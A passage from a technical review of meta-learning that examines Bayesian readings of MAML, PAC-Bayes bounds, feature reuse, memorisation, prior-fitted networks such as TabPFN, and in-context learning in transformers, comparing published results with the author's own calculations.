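The middle line is the penalty for few examples. It is large if adaptation moves the posteriors far from the prior, and it vanishes as p grows. The last line is the penalty for few tasks. It is large if training has moved R far from the hyper-prior, and it vanishes only as N grows.

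This guarantee is uninformative at few-shot sample sizes. With p = 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, for any number of training tasks, even if both KL terms are zero (author's own calculation).

Amit and Meir used the bound as a training objective, with far more data per task. They created tasks from the MNIST digits by permuting either the labels or some of the pixels. Each training task had 60,000 examples, and each new task had 2,000. The table shows the error on new tasks after training on five label-permutation tasks or ten pixel-permutation tasks.

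| Method | Permuted labels | Permuted pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 2.27% | 7.92% |
| MAML | 1.16% | 3.77% |
| PAC-Bayes objective, best version for labels | 0.75% | 3.54% |
| Variational hierarchical Bayes | 0.85% | 3.52% |
| Objective from an earlier, looser bound | 82.8% | 74.9% |

With five training tasks, the penalty for having few tasks is by itself at least 0.81 in the bound above (author's own calculation), so the bound does not explain why the error was below 1%. It also assumes that new tasks have the same distribution of sample sizes as the training tasks, which was not the case here. The bound is better understood as a source of a useful regulariser. A variational Bayesian objective worked about as well, which suggests that the learned prior mattered more than the exact form of the penalty. The form can still matter, because the looser bound penalised complexity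 so heavily that the network learned almost nothing.

In the label experiment, a prior learned from one or two tasks did worse than learning from scratch, while one learned from three or more did better. The Gaussian example has a similar threshold, with one training task giving no benefit on average.

Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *PACOH*, derive a bound that adds the penalties without square roots:

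training loss + (1/a + 1/(Nb)) KL(R ‖ R₀) + (1/(Nb)) Σᵢ E KL(qᵢ ‖ P) + C

The positive constants a and b can be chosen in advance. The second term is the cost of learning the prior, and it now vanishes as the number of tasks grows, even if p is small. In Amit and Meir's bound, part of that cost remains in the penalty for few examples. The third term is the cost of adapting to each task. For losses between 0 and 1,

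C = a/(8N) + b/(8p) + log(1/δ)/√N

which covers the remaining uncertainty from finite samples of tasks and examples.

With a = √N, b = √p, 1,000 tasks, five examples each and δ = 0.05, C is 0.15, and each nat of average KL between posterior and prior adds 0.45 (author's own calculation). In the Gaussian example, five observations move the posterior an average of 0.41 nats from the prior. A guarantee for few-shot learning is possible in principle, but only if adaptation keeps the posterior very close to the prior. A network that adapts thousands of weights could easily move it too far.

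The bound also has a version for unbounded losses, such as the negative log-likelihood, provided that extreme values are rare enough. With this loss, a = N, b = p and exact Bayesian posteriors, the training loss and the cost of adaptation combine into

−(1/(Np)) Σᵢ E log p(Sᵢ | P)

This is the empirical Bayes objective, averaged over priors drawn from R, so minimising the bound amounts to empirical Bayes with a penalty on the learned prior. The penalty weakens as the number of tasks grows. Unlike MAML, this method needs no query set to guard against overfitting, and it avoids the nested optimisation in Amit and Meir's approach.

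The hyper-posterior that minimises the bound has a closed form, up to a normalising constant. With the same a and b, it is

R\*(P) ∝ R₀(P) Πᵢ p(Sᵢ | P)^(1/(p+1))

A fully Bayesian learner would use an exponent of 1. With five examples per task, the exponent here is 1/6, so the learner draws conclusions about the prior as if it had seen only a sixth as many tasks. This caution helps when the model may be wrong but wastes information when it is right. Choosing a = N and b = p also reduces the KL penalties but leaves a gap in the bound that never vanishes. Rothfuss and colleagues report that their methods could learn useful priors from as few as five tasks.

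### Is Bayesian MAML provably better?

In *Is Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta Learning Better than Model-Agnostic Meta Learning, Provably?*, Chen and Chen (2022) prove that Bayesian MAML is better than MAML for linear regression. They compare one-step MAML with a learner that computes an exact Gaussian posterior around the starting point. They split the risk on new tasks into the optimal population risk, which is the risk with an ideal starting point, and the statistical error from estimating that starting point from a finite number of tasks.

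They first show that, for any MAML step size, some prior strength gives the Bayesian learner a lower optimal population risk. However, they define this risk in the limit of unlimited adaptation data on the new task, where the data determine φ completely and the prior has no effect. One-step MAML still makes errors in this limit because a single step size cannot suit tasks whose losses have different curvature.

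For example, let half the tasks have curvature 0.5 and half have curvature 2, with a between-task variance of 1. The best single step has size 0.52 and leaves an excess error of 0.14, even with unlimited data. Ten steps of size 0.5 reduce this error to less than 0.001 (author's calculation). If every task had the same curvature in every direction, one step of the right size would solve them all and MAML would have no excess error. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that MAML's excess risk be positive.

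Chen and Chen prove the same advantage for implicit MAML, which produces a point estimate, so the result does not require averaging over a posterior either. The theorem compares a full solution of a regularised problem with a single gradient step. Its Bayesian learner also has an unusual prior, whose precision grows in proportion to the number of support examples, much like the implicit prior of MAML with a mean loss. With a fixed prior, the excess error would disappear in this limit, however strong the prior was.

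The results on statistical error are more relevant to small meta-training sets. As the number of tasks grows, the error falls at the same rate for both learners, so any advantage is in the constants. Chen and Chen calculate the leading constant for isotropic Gaussian inputs, when the number of dimensions and the number of examples per task both grow and the ratio of dimensions to examples approaches η. The smallest possible constant is 1 + η for MAML. For the Bayesian learner it is 1 if η is at most 1, and no more than η otherwise. With half as many dimensions as examples, the smallest constant is 1.5 for MAML and 1 for the Bayesian learner.

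This comparison tunes each method to minimise its own constant rather than its error on new tasks. MAML's constant approaches 1 + η as its step size and the share of data in the support set both go to zero (author's own calculation), a limit in which MAML no longer adapts. The comparison also omits a factor that multiplies the constant in the full statistical error and depends on the step size or the prior strength. In the paper's one-dimensional simulation with few examples, MAML had the largest statistical error, followed by the Bayesian learner and then training without adaptation.

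Chen and Chen also trained small neural networks on sine waves of varying amplitude, frequency and phase. Bayesian MAML reached the lowest test error, while MAML eventually began to overfit with 100 training tasks. The difference between them shrank with more tasks or more examples. This is evidence that the advantage can extend to nonlinear models when data are scarce, but the proof does not cover such models. In the five-observation example, tuned MAML and the exact posterior have the same squared error, so Bayesian MAML does not always predict better from few examples.

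### Giving a network a known prior

In most applications nobody knows the true distribution of tasks, so nobody can check whether a network has learned the right prior. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, avoid this difficulty by starting with a prior they chose. They wanted to explain how people learn languages from little experience. Bayesian models with strong built-in preferences can learn from a few examples in controlled settings, but are usually too restrictive to handle natural text. Neural networks can handle it, but they need far more text than people do.

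Their method uses MAML to transfer a Bayesian model's inductive biases to a network. They sample many artificial languages from the Bayesian model's prior and run MAML with each language as one task. The resulting weights are the starting point for learning a new language. The network does not need the Bayesian model's inference procedure to learn from these tasks. After training, it could learn formal linguistic patterns from a few examples, as the Bayesian model can. It could also learn aspects of English syntax from a corpus of natural language, where it outperformed a standard network on recursion, in which phrases contain other phrases of the same kind, and on priming, in which encountering a structure makes it more likely to recur.

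The learned starting point helped in this second result even though its prior was over artificial languages and English is not a sample from it. The Gaussian example shows that a mismatched prior can help when the mismatch is small relative to the uncertainty the data leave. A large corpus also gives the network more opportunity to correct a poor starting point.

A network that learns well from few examples may not have acquired the intended prior. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (2026) describes a two-layer recurrent network with a language-specific phase that combines epochs of stochastic gradient descent with an epoch of Adam, a different optimiser. Any implicit prior depends on this procedure as well as on the initial weights. The title of a paper cited in the comment, *Meta-learning neural mechanisms rather than bayesian priors*, suggests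 a rival explanation. Training on artificial languages might give a network reusable mechanisms, such as a way to count symbols, without making the weight it gives each language match that language's probability under the prior.

These explanations can be tested when the prior is known. One could choose a few strings that two languages are equally likely to generate, under a prior that favours the first language four to one. A network that had acquired this prior should, after adapting to the strings, give about 80% of its probability to the first language's continuations where the two languages differ. Meta-training with even odds instead should lower that figure to about 50%. If the figure stayed the same, the training would have taught the network something useful for learning languages, but not the intended prior over them.

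## Testing whether the prior accounts for few-shot accuracy

Meta-learners can score well on few-shot benchmarks for reasons largely unrelated to a learned prior. On the Bayesian account, MAML's accuracy comes from a prior centred on its learned initial parameters. If so, the prior should help most when examples are fewest and reduce accuracy when new tasks differ from the training tasks.

A rival account is that the outer loop mainly learns good image features, and that almost any classifier built on them will work. If so, freezing the features during adaptation should make little difference. A stronger version is that even the features can be learned without meta-learning, so a network trained in the ordinary way on the same images should match MAML. The network may also have memorised the training tasks, in which case its predictions would stay the same even if the support set had the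 wrong labels.

### Freezing the features

Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, trained MAML on miniImageNet as usual, then froze parts of the network when adapting it to new tasks. The network has four convolutional layers (the body) and a final linear layer (the head). Accuracy was 46.9% at one shot and 63.1% at five shots when every layer could adapt, and 46.3% and 61.0% when the whole body was frozen.

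They also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The score was above 0.9 throughout the body and below 0.5 in the head. This pattern was already present a third of the way through training. The head has to change in any case because classes are numbered arbitrarily, so "wolf" may be class 1 in one task and class 4 in the next.

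Raghu and colleagues then removed the body's inner loop from training as well, and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". In a further variant, NIL, they trained a network with ANIL, discarded its head at test time, and labelled each query image by how similar its features were to those of the support images.

| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
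|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 93.7% | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| ANIL | 96.2% | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| NIL | 96.7% | 48.0% | 62.2% |

ANIL was also 1.7 times faster than MAML per training step and 4.1 times faster at test time.

These results favour the feature account, but the step size may explain part of them. Raghu and colleagues used ten test-time steps of size 0.01, which imply a prior variance of about 0.1 in weakly curved directions. With such a narrow prior, the body would stay near its starting point whether or not a larger change would help. Freezing the body also reduced accuracy more at five shots than at one, as one would expect if the extra examples contained information the body could use.

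### Adapting the body instead of the head

*BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) does the opposite of ANIL. Its inner loop freezes the head and adapts only the body, in a single step of size 0.5 for the four-layer network. The table gives 5-way, 5-shot accuracy when the training and test images come from the same dataset and when they come from different datasets.

| Training → test images | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
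|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet → miniImageNet | 61.8% | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| Cars → Cars | 53.2% | 62.0% | 75.2% |
| miniImageNet → Cars | 44.6% | 46.6% | 50.6% |
| Cars → miniImageNet | 30.6% | 35.4% | 44.5% |

A learner can therefore change its features a lot and still do well. Most of the change was in the last convolutional layer, while the earlier layers kept their general features.

However, another of their experiments weakens the comparison with ANIL. Oh and colleagues removed the head and assigned each query image to the class whose average features were most similar to the image's own. On miniImageNet, BOIL's features gave 32.0% accuracy before adaptation and 64.6% after it. ANIL's features gave 66.1% without adaptation, almost as much as the complete BOIL model. For the network trained on miniImageNet and tested on cars, ANIL's features gave 49.6%, compared with 50.6% for BOIL.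 In these two tests, most of BOIL's lead over ANIL comes from the poor head that ANIL obtains in one gradient step. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL better, but report that BOIL is still more accurate when each method has its best settings.

### Is a shared feature extractor a prior?

In the hierarchical model, MAML, ANIL and BOIL differ in which weights they treat as task parameters φ. ANIL puts the head in φ and the body in the shared parameters θ, as VERSA does. BOIL does the reverse, and MAML puts every weight in φ. Freezing a layer is equivalent to giving its weights a zero-variance prior, so feature reuse is a special case of the Bayesian account.

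In a linear model, learning the features is equivalent to learning the covariance of a Gaussian prior over each task's regression weights. Suppose these weights are φ = Bw, where the matrix B defines k features of the d inputs and w is the task's head. If w has a standard Gaussian prior, then φ has a Gaussian prior with covariance BBᵀ, so tasks vary in only k directions.

Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022), in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations*, prove that both algorithms can recover the right features in this model. With unlimited data, one outer step of first-order ANIL on n tasks is

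B ← B (I − (β/n) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ) + B\* (β/n) Σᵢ w\*ᵢwᵢᵀ

where wᵢ is the adapted head for task i, and B\* and w\*ᵢ are the true features and head. The first term shrinks the old features and the second adds the true ones. If the adapted heads point in all k directions, every step improves the features in all of them. Without an inner loop, every task uses the same head, both sums have rank one, and a step can improve the features in at most one direction.

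The proof shows that ANIL approaches the true features exponentially fast if the tasks are diverse and the starting point is suitable. MAML must start closer to the true features, and closer still when k is large or the tasks are less diverse, because changing the features in the inner loop can interfere with learning them. With limited data, ANIL needs on the order of k³ + k³d/n examples per task, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas solving each task separately takes on the order of d. For d = 1,000, ANIL needs far fewer examples at k = 3 but could lose this advantage at k = 10, where k³ is also 1,000.

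Collins and colleagues compare meta-learning with training a single head for all tasks. Ordinary pre-training is different because a network trained to distinguish 64 classes has a separate weight vector for each one, so it also has diverse heads. Raghu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At one shot, features trained with one head shared by all tasks gave 26.5% accuracy, less than the 32.9% from random features. Ordinary training on all the classes gave 39.7%, and MAML gave 48.4%.

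If a shared feature extractor counts as a prior, every pre-trained network has one, and the Bayesian account explains very little by itself. A more informative question is whether meta-training learns anything useful about the head. In standard image benchmarks there is little to learn. Because the class numbers are random, the best starting point gives every class the same weight vector, so the softmax gives every class the same probability. Oh and colleagues measured accuracy of about 20%, which is chance level, for MAML, ANIL and BOIL before adaptation. Meta-training can still learn how large the head's weights should be and which features they should rely on.

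### Plain classifiers as baselines

In 2019 and 2020, several groups tested whether meta-training was needed. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify all the training classes at once, froze the body, and fitted a new linear head to each support set. In a variant, Baseline++, the head compares directions in feature space (cosine similarity) instead of taking a weighted sum.

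*A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019) started from a similar pre-trained network but fine-tuned all its weights on the support set, with the same settings for every dataset and number of shots. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) kept the features fixed and fitted a regularised logistic regression.

The table pairs each baseline with a meta-learner that used the same type of network and the same training classes. MetaOptNet is a meta-learner whose inner loop fits a support vector machine to the features.

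| 5-way miniImageNet | Network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, linear head | Four layers | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, Baseline++ | Four layers | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| First-order MAML | Four layers | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| Dhillon and colleagues, fine-tuning | Wide residual network | 59.6% | 79.9% |
| LEO | Wide residual network | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Tian and colleagues, logistic regression | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
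| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |

LEO beats fine-tuning by 2 points at one shot and trails it by 2 at five. The Bayesian account would predict this pattern, since LEO's prior seems to help only when data are scarcest. But Tian and colleagues' baseline matches LEO at one shot with a smaller network and fewer training classes, so better pre-training alone may remove LEO's advantage. When they also trained a second copy of the network to imitate the first, accuracy rose to 64.8% at one shot and 82.1% at five.

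Dhillon and colleagues' best-known result, 65.7% one-shot accuracy without the extra training classes, is not comparable with these figures because that version uses data that the other methods do not. It also adjusts the network to make its predictions on the unlabelled query images more confident.

Differences in training can affect accuracy more than differences between methods. Adding data augmentation raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' linear baseline from 36.4% to 42.1% at one shot and from 54.5% to 62.5% at five. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) reports that a similar baseline improved from 53.6% to 59.2% after the optimiser, learning rate and batch size were changed. The 9-point gap that Raghu and colleagues found between MAML's features and those from ordinary training may therefore reflect a weak training recipe.

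Tian and colleagues' baseline is itself a MAP estimate, because penalising the squared size of the head's weights is equivalent to giving them a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The default logistic regression in the scikit-learn library adds ½‖w‖² to the summed loss, so the prior variance is 1 for any number of shots. This scaling is correct, and MAML with a mean loss lacks it. The success of such baselines is evidence against the need for meta-training, but not against the usefulness of a prior.

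Chen and colleagues also trained on miniImageNet and tested on photographs of birds. At five shots, the linear baseline reached 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. Giving MAML 100 adaptation steps improved it considerably. This could be because the extra steps widened a prior that was too narrow for the new tasks (the Bayesian account) or because the head needed more training (the feature account). A test with a change of domain cannot distinguish these explanations unless it also separates the features from the head.

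### Comparisons by task diversity

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) came closer to such a separation in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*. They trained models to convergence with MAML and with ordinary training, using the same architecture and optimiser, and combined each starting point with each way of adapting. The table shows 5-way, 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet.

| Starting point | Five MAML steps | Logistic regression on frozen features |
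|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 34.2% | 40.2% |
| Ordinary classification | 25.1% | 60.1% |
| MAML | 62.4% | 59.7% |

With logistic regression, MAML's features and the ordinary network's are equally good. Only MAML's starting point works with MAML's inner loop, which supports the earlier conclusion that any prior it has learned is specific to that procedure. But the 25.1% figure exaggerates the contrast, because the ordinary network had 64 outputs and Miranda and colleagues therefore gave it MAML's initial head, which had been trained with different features. MAML's own adaptation beats logistic regression on its features by 2.7 points, with intervals of about ±1.5.

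They suggest that miniImageNet hides any advantage of meta-learning because its tasks are too similar. To measure the similarity, they represent each task by the diagonal of a Fisher information matrix, whose entries indicate how much each weight of a fixed network matters for the task. A benchmark's diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the representations of pairs of tasks. For miniImageNet it was between 0.06 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1.

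Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, extended the comparison to 21 benchmarks. They measured the difference in accuracy in units of its standard deviation across tasks. On average, pre-training led by 0.09 on low-diversity benchmarks and MAML led by 0.105 on high-diversity ones. Both differences are below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect.

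These averages leave out comparisons in which the two methods were within one percentage point of each other. Including them reduces MAML's lead at high diversity to about 0.04 (author's own calculation). The averages also hide large differences in both directions. Among the low-diversity benchmarks, pre-training led by 1.3 standard deviations on textures, and first-order MAML led by 1.0 on aircraft. Diversity, at least as this coefficient measures it, cannot be the main reason for either result.

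The 2022 experiments on synthetic tasks had the opposite result, with ordinary training gaining an advantage as diversity increased. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that MAML uses diverse data better than pre-training does, but notes that the 2023 comparison covers only MAML, the simplest meta-learning algorithm. The evidence so far does not establish that diversity favours either approach.

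### When a learner memorises its tasks

A meta-learner can reach a very low query loss in training without learning to use the support set. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. In their main example, each task is one object photographed from several angles, and the learner has to predict the object's orientation relative to a reference pose. The reference pose differs from object to object, and the learner can infer it only from the labelled support images.

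But the network can recognise a training object from the query image alone. If it has stored the reference poses of all the training objects in θ, it can predict every orientation without the support set. In MAML, such a θ already fits each support set perfectly, so the inner gradient is zero and adaptation leaves θ unchanged. The query loss is zero too, so the outer loop stays at this solution. On a new object, the stored poses are useless, and training has not prepared the network to learn the object's reference pose from a few examples.

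The outer loop maximises log p(Q | S, θ), and memorisation achieves the highest possible value on the training tasks. A high value therefore does not guarantee that the learner performs inference. The hierarchical model does not account for this problem because it assumes that inputs carry no information about φ, but here the image identifies the object and therefore its reference pose.

Random class numbers prevent memorisation in ordinary few-shot classification because the same photograph of a wolf needs different labels in different tasks, so no single function can fit them all. Oh and colleagues measured chance-level accuracy before adaptation, which confirms that their networks had not memorised the tasks. In the pose problem, adding a new random angle to all of an object's labels every time it appears in training could prevent memorisation in the same way.

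Yin and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much information the shared weights can store. They add noise to those weights and penalise the KL divergence between the noisy weights' distribution and a fixed prior, much like the penalty on the learned prior in two-level PAC-Bayes bounds. Storing one reference pose to within a tenth of a turn takes at least log 10 = 2.3 nats, so storing poses for 50 objects takes at least 115 nats (author's own calculation). A general method for working out the pose from the support set takes the same amount of information for any number of objects, so with a suitable penalty it becomes the better solution.

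A simple check is to give the trained network support sets with incorrect labels, on both training and new tasks. If its accuracy on the correct query labels does not fall, it is not using the support set. Comparing performance on training and new tasks is not enough, because features that overfit the training images may also cause a gap.

### Does the outer loop need separate query data?

Splitting each task's data into support and query sets protects against overfitting within the task, but it can also increase estimation error. In *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021) study a linear model in which the outer loop learns the centre of a quadratic penalty, as in implicit MAML. When the data come from linear models, both splitting the data and scoring the adapted parameters on the same examples used for adaptation lead to the best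 prior mean, but the method without the split has less error. When the linear model is wrong, only the method with the split is guaranteed to target the best prior mean.

The five-observation example from the previous section shows where the cost comes from. Suppose each training task has ten observations with noise variance 1, tasks have variance 0.25 around θ, and the prior mean keeps its weight of 4/9. If five observations serve for adaptation and five for scoring, the value of θ that minimises one task's outer loss is

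(ȳ_Q − (5/9) ȳ_S) / (4/9)

where ȳ_S and ȳ_Q are the averages of the two halves. This has a variance of 1.58 around the true prior mean. If all ten observations serve both purposes, the minimiser is simply their average, with a variance of 0.35. A fixed split therefore needs 4.5 times as many tasks to estimate θ equally well. Most meta-learners avoid much of this cost by drawing new splits from the same data. In this example, using each half once for adaptation and once for scoring brings the variance back to 0.35 (author's own calculation).

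The split matters much more if the outer loop also learns how strong the prior should be, since without held-out data it would choose a flat one. Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021) show a related effect for linear features in *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*. They find that the split favours low-dimensional representations, which let a new task be learned from fewer examples, while training without a split favours high-dimensional ones.

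Suppose a least-squares head fits k features to ten noisy points, and two features are enough to describe every task. With noise variance 1, the expected squared error is 1 − k/10 on the fitted points and 1 + k/10 on new labels at the same inputs. Going from two features to five lowers the error on the fitted points from 0.8 to 0.5, but raises the error on new labels from 1.2 to 1.5. Of these two losses, only the one on separate data penalises the three unnecessary features, though a correct marginal likelihood would also penalise them.

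### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Varying the number of shots can help separate the effect of a better prior from that of better features, if the two learners keep the same settings throughout. In the Gaussian example, the benefit of a correct prior almost vanishes by twenty observations. An advantage from better features can remain, because if one learner's frozen features miss a direction in which tasks vary, and this adds 0.1 to the error, more examples will not remove it. A gap that closes as the number of shots grows therefore suggests a better prior over the head, while a gap that levels off suggests better features.

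To test the effect of the prior directly, one can freeze a single set of features and change only how the head is fitted. One version would use logistic regression with a zero-centred prior whose width is tuned on validation tasks, and the other would use a prior whose mean and covariance are learned from the training tasks. Any consistent difference must then come from the prior over the head. The standard image benchmarks suit this experiment poorly because their class numbers are random, so the training tasks provide no useful information about the prior mean. Regression tasks, or classes with fixed meanings such as "healthy" and "diseased", would be better.

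The same set-up can shift the task distribution without changing the inputs, whereas replacing photographs of everyday objects with photographs of birds changes both. If the average head moves but the features remain sufficient, the feature account predicts no particular harm. The Bayesian account predicts an added error that grows with the square of the shift and shrinks with the number of shots, at the rate calculated in the previous section.

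Comparison with an exact posterior, where one exists, is the strictest test, provided that the number of examples also varies. In the synthetic experiment by Iakovleva and colleagues, the inference network multiplies the sum of the observations by a learned constant to obtain the posterior mean. With five observations, a noise variance of 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, the correct constant is 1/6, and the network can match the exact posterior. With twenty observations, the correct constant is 1/21. A network that still used 1/6 would have an expected squared error of 6.0, compared with 0.05 for exact inference and 1.0 for always guessing zero (author's own calculation).

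## Applying the reading to in-context learning and test-time training

Most few-shot learning now happens in large transformers. The user puts labelled examples and then a query in the model's input, and the model predicts the answer without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are a support set. In-context learning is fully amortised in the sense used earlier, because one forward pass replaces both inferring φ and averaging over it.

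Test-time training takes gradient steps on the support set before the model predicts. This corresponds to semi-amortised inference, since the steps refine a prediction that already depends on the support set. The task parameters φ are the change in the weights, which starts at zero for every task. Unlike MAML's outer loop, ordinary pre-training does not prepare the weights for these steps.

In-context learning need not compute φ, and *Iterative Amortized Inference* notes that it is hard to identify which activations represent the task. Most tests of the Bayesian account therefore compare predictions.

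### Prior-fitted networks

The comparison is cleanest when the training tasks come from a known prior. Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks (PFNs) for this purpose in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes their training as a loop of three steps:

1. Sample a complete synthetic dataset from the prior.
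2. Split it into a context, which serves as the support set, and held-out query points.
3. Update the network to reduce the negative log probability it gives to the held-out labels.

The prior can be any program that generates datasets, even if nobody can write down its density. For a given support set S and query input x\*, let p be the exact posterior predictive and q the network's output. The expected loss is

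E[−log q(y\* | x\*, S)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where H(p) is the entropy of p, which training cannot change. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals p. This is the ML-PIP objective with the integral over φ absorbed into the network. Training draws no samples of φ, so the sampling bias that collapsed VERSA's variances cannot arise.

In the running example, an ideal PFN would output the exact posterior predictive at x\* = 2, with mean 3 and variance 6, without computing a slope. If the prior allowed only the slopes 2 and −1, the ideal output would have peaks at 4 and −2. A network that outputs probabilities for many small intervals can represent either distribution.

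Müller and colleagues found that PFNs could approximate the posterior predictive distributions of Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The PFNs were orders of magnitude faster than both stochastic variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard sampling method.

However, a PFN trained in this way predicts each query point separately, so in the hat-and-smile task it would treat the ten labels as independent. A user can recover joint predictions by sampling a label for one photograph, adding it to the context and predicting the next, but this takes one pass per photograph.

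### TabPFN

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by its developer, Prior Labs, describes the program that serves as the prior. To generate a table, the program first draws the numbers of rows and columns, then a random graph that determines which variables influence which. It fills the variables at the top of the graph with noise and computes the others from their parents with randomly chosen functions. It then picks some variables as features and one as the target, and post-processes the table. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of such data and no real tables.

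The current version, TabPFN-3.5, handles up to a million rows, compared with a thousand for the first version (Prior Labs, *TabPFN-3.5*, September 2026). On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, it took a tenth of the time Google's TabFM did and led it by 84 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 62% of comparisons (author's own calculation). The ranking has since become closer. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) reported that an Amazon model with a broader mix of synthetic data led the single models on the same benchmark.

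TabPFN-3.5 is weaker when new rows differ systematically from the training rows. On BeyondArena, which includes tests on later time periods and unseen groups, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did best on grouped, temporal and very large datasets. On grouped and temporal datasets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of these ensembles.

Prior Labs addressed these cases partly by changing the prior to include synthetic tables whose test rows come from a different group. A Bayesian would expect this to help, but the new version also has a wider network and new encodings, so the benchmark results do not isolate the effect of the new prior.

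TabPFN-3.5 also averages eight predictions, each made from a different permutation of the dataset. If the prior ignores the order of rows and columns, an exact posterior predictive would be the same for every permutation, and averaging would add nothing. The need for averaging suggests the network's approximation is still imperfect.

### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on many real datasets changes the prior, whereas fine-tuning on one new dataset is a form of test-time training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists Real-TabPFN as an example of the first kind because the model continues its synthetic pre-training on real tables. A good prior does not require real data, though. TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic tables, beat a tuned ensemble of the later Real-TabPFN-2.5 by 72 Elo points, partly because of its new architecture.

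*Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured expected calibration error before and after fine-tuning on three collections of datasets. In the table, "episodic" means fine-tuning with a meta-learning objective.

| Model and fine-tuning | TALENT | OpenML-CC18 | TabZilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, none | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| TabPFN, episodic | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
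| TabPFN, supervised | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| TabICL, none | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| TabICL, episodic | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.203 |
| Mitra, none | 0.224 | 0.214 | 0.195 |
| Mitra, episodic | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.089 |

Fine-tuning barely changed TabPFN's calibration, made TabICL's worse and greatly improved that of Mitra, the predecessor of Mitra-v2. This fits the idea that a model with a suitable prior has little to gain from fine-tuning. But Mitra's predictions on TALENT were still worse overall than TabPFN's after fine-tuning, with a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.35, compared with 0.15.

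### How closely in-context learning matches Bayesian inference

Several experiments have compared transformers with exact answers. *Universal priors* (2026) trained a transformer on a random mixture of two, five or ten priors, for which the exact hierarchical Bayes estimator is easy to compute. The experimenters chose mixtures on which even that estimator had substantial regret, meaning excess error from not knowing which prior was correct. The transformer's distance from the exact estimator was small compared with this regret, so it was approximating that estimator rather than using some other accurate method.

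*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained a ten-layer transformer on mixtures of linear regression tasks. The transformer approximated the Bayesian prediction in varied settings, but less closely on harder problems with more input dimensions or more mixture components.

Context length is another source of error. When a transformer's context is longer than those in training, *Universal priors* models it as using an α-posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power α. If α is below 1, each example counts as less than one. A network that averages its examples would behave this way. If it learned the five-observation task from the earlier section and then received 20 observations, it would still give the sample mean a weight of 5/9 instead of 20/24. Its expected squared error would be 0.065, compared with 0.042 for exact inference and 0.050 for the plain average (author's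 own calculation).

In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose instead that tabular foundation models generalise largely by retrieval, finding relevant examples in the context and combining their labels. TabPFN-3's classifier has this form, since its last layer outputs a weighted average of the context labels.

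A model that uses retrieval may still be doing Bayesian inference, because the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is also a weighted sum of the observed labels. In simple retrieval, the weights depend only on each example's similarity to the query, whereas Bayesian weights also depend on the noise level and on how much the examples duplicate one another. A test could add near-copies of one noisy example, together with their labels. If the copies repeat the original's measurement error, they carry no new information and should barely change a Bayesian prediction. The test is fair only if the training prior includes such copies.

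The evidence is weaker for language models trained on ordinary text, because nobody knows their prior or can compute the exact posterior predictive. Wakayama and Suzuki cite a proof by Xie and colleagues that posterior prediction can emerge from text generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models. This makes the Bayesian account plausible for language models, but real text may not have that structure.

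### Gradient descent inside a transformer

In-context learning can also carry out MAML's inner loop without changing any weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) constructs a transformer layer that does this using linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and weights each example by its inner product with the query.

For linear regression starting from parameters θ, a gradient step of size α on N examples changes the prediction at x\* by

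(α/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x\*)

A linear attention layer can compute this sum directly, with the inner product xᵢ·x\* as the attention weight and the error yᵢ − θ·xᵢ as the value. In the running example, with α = 0.25, the layer adds 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1 to the initial prediction of 2, giving 3, the same as after MAML's inner step. If the layer also updates the errors of the support examples, the next layer can take a second step.

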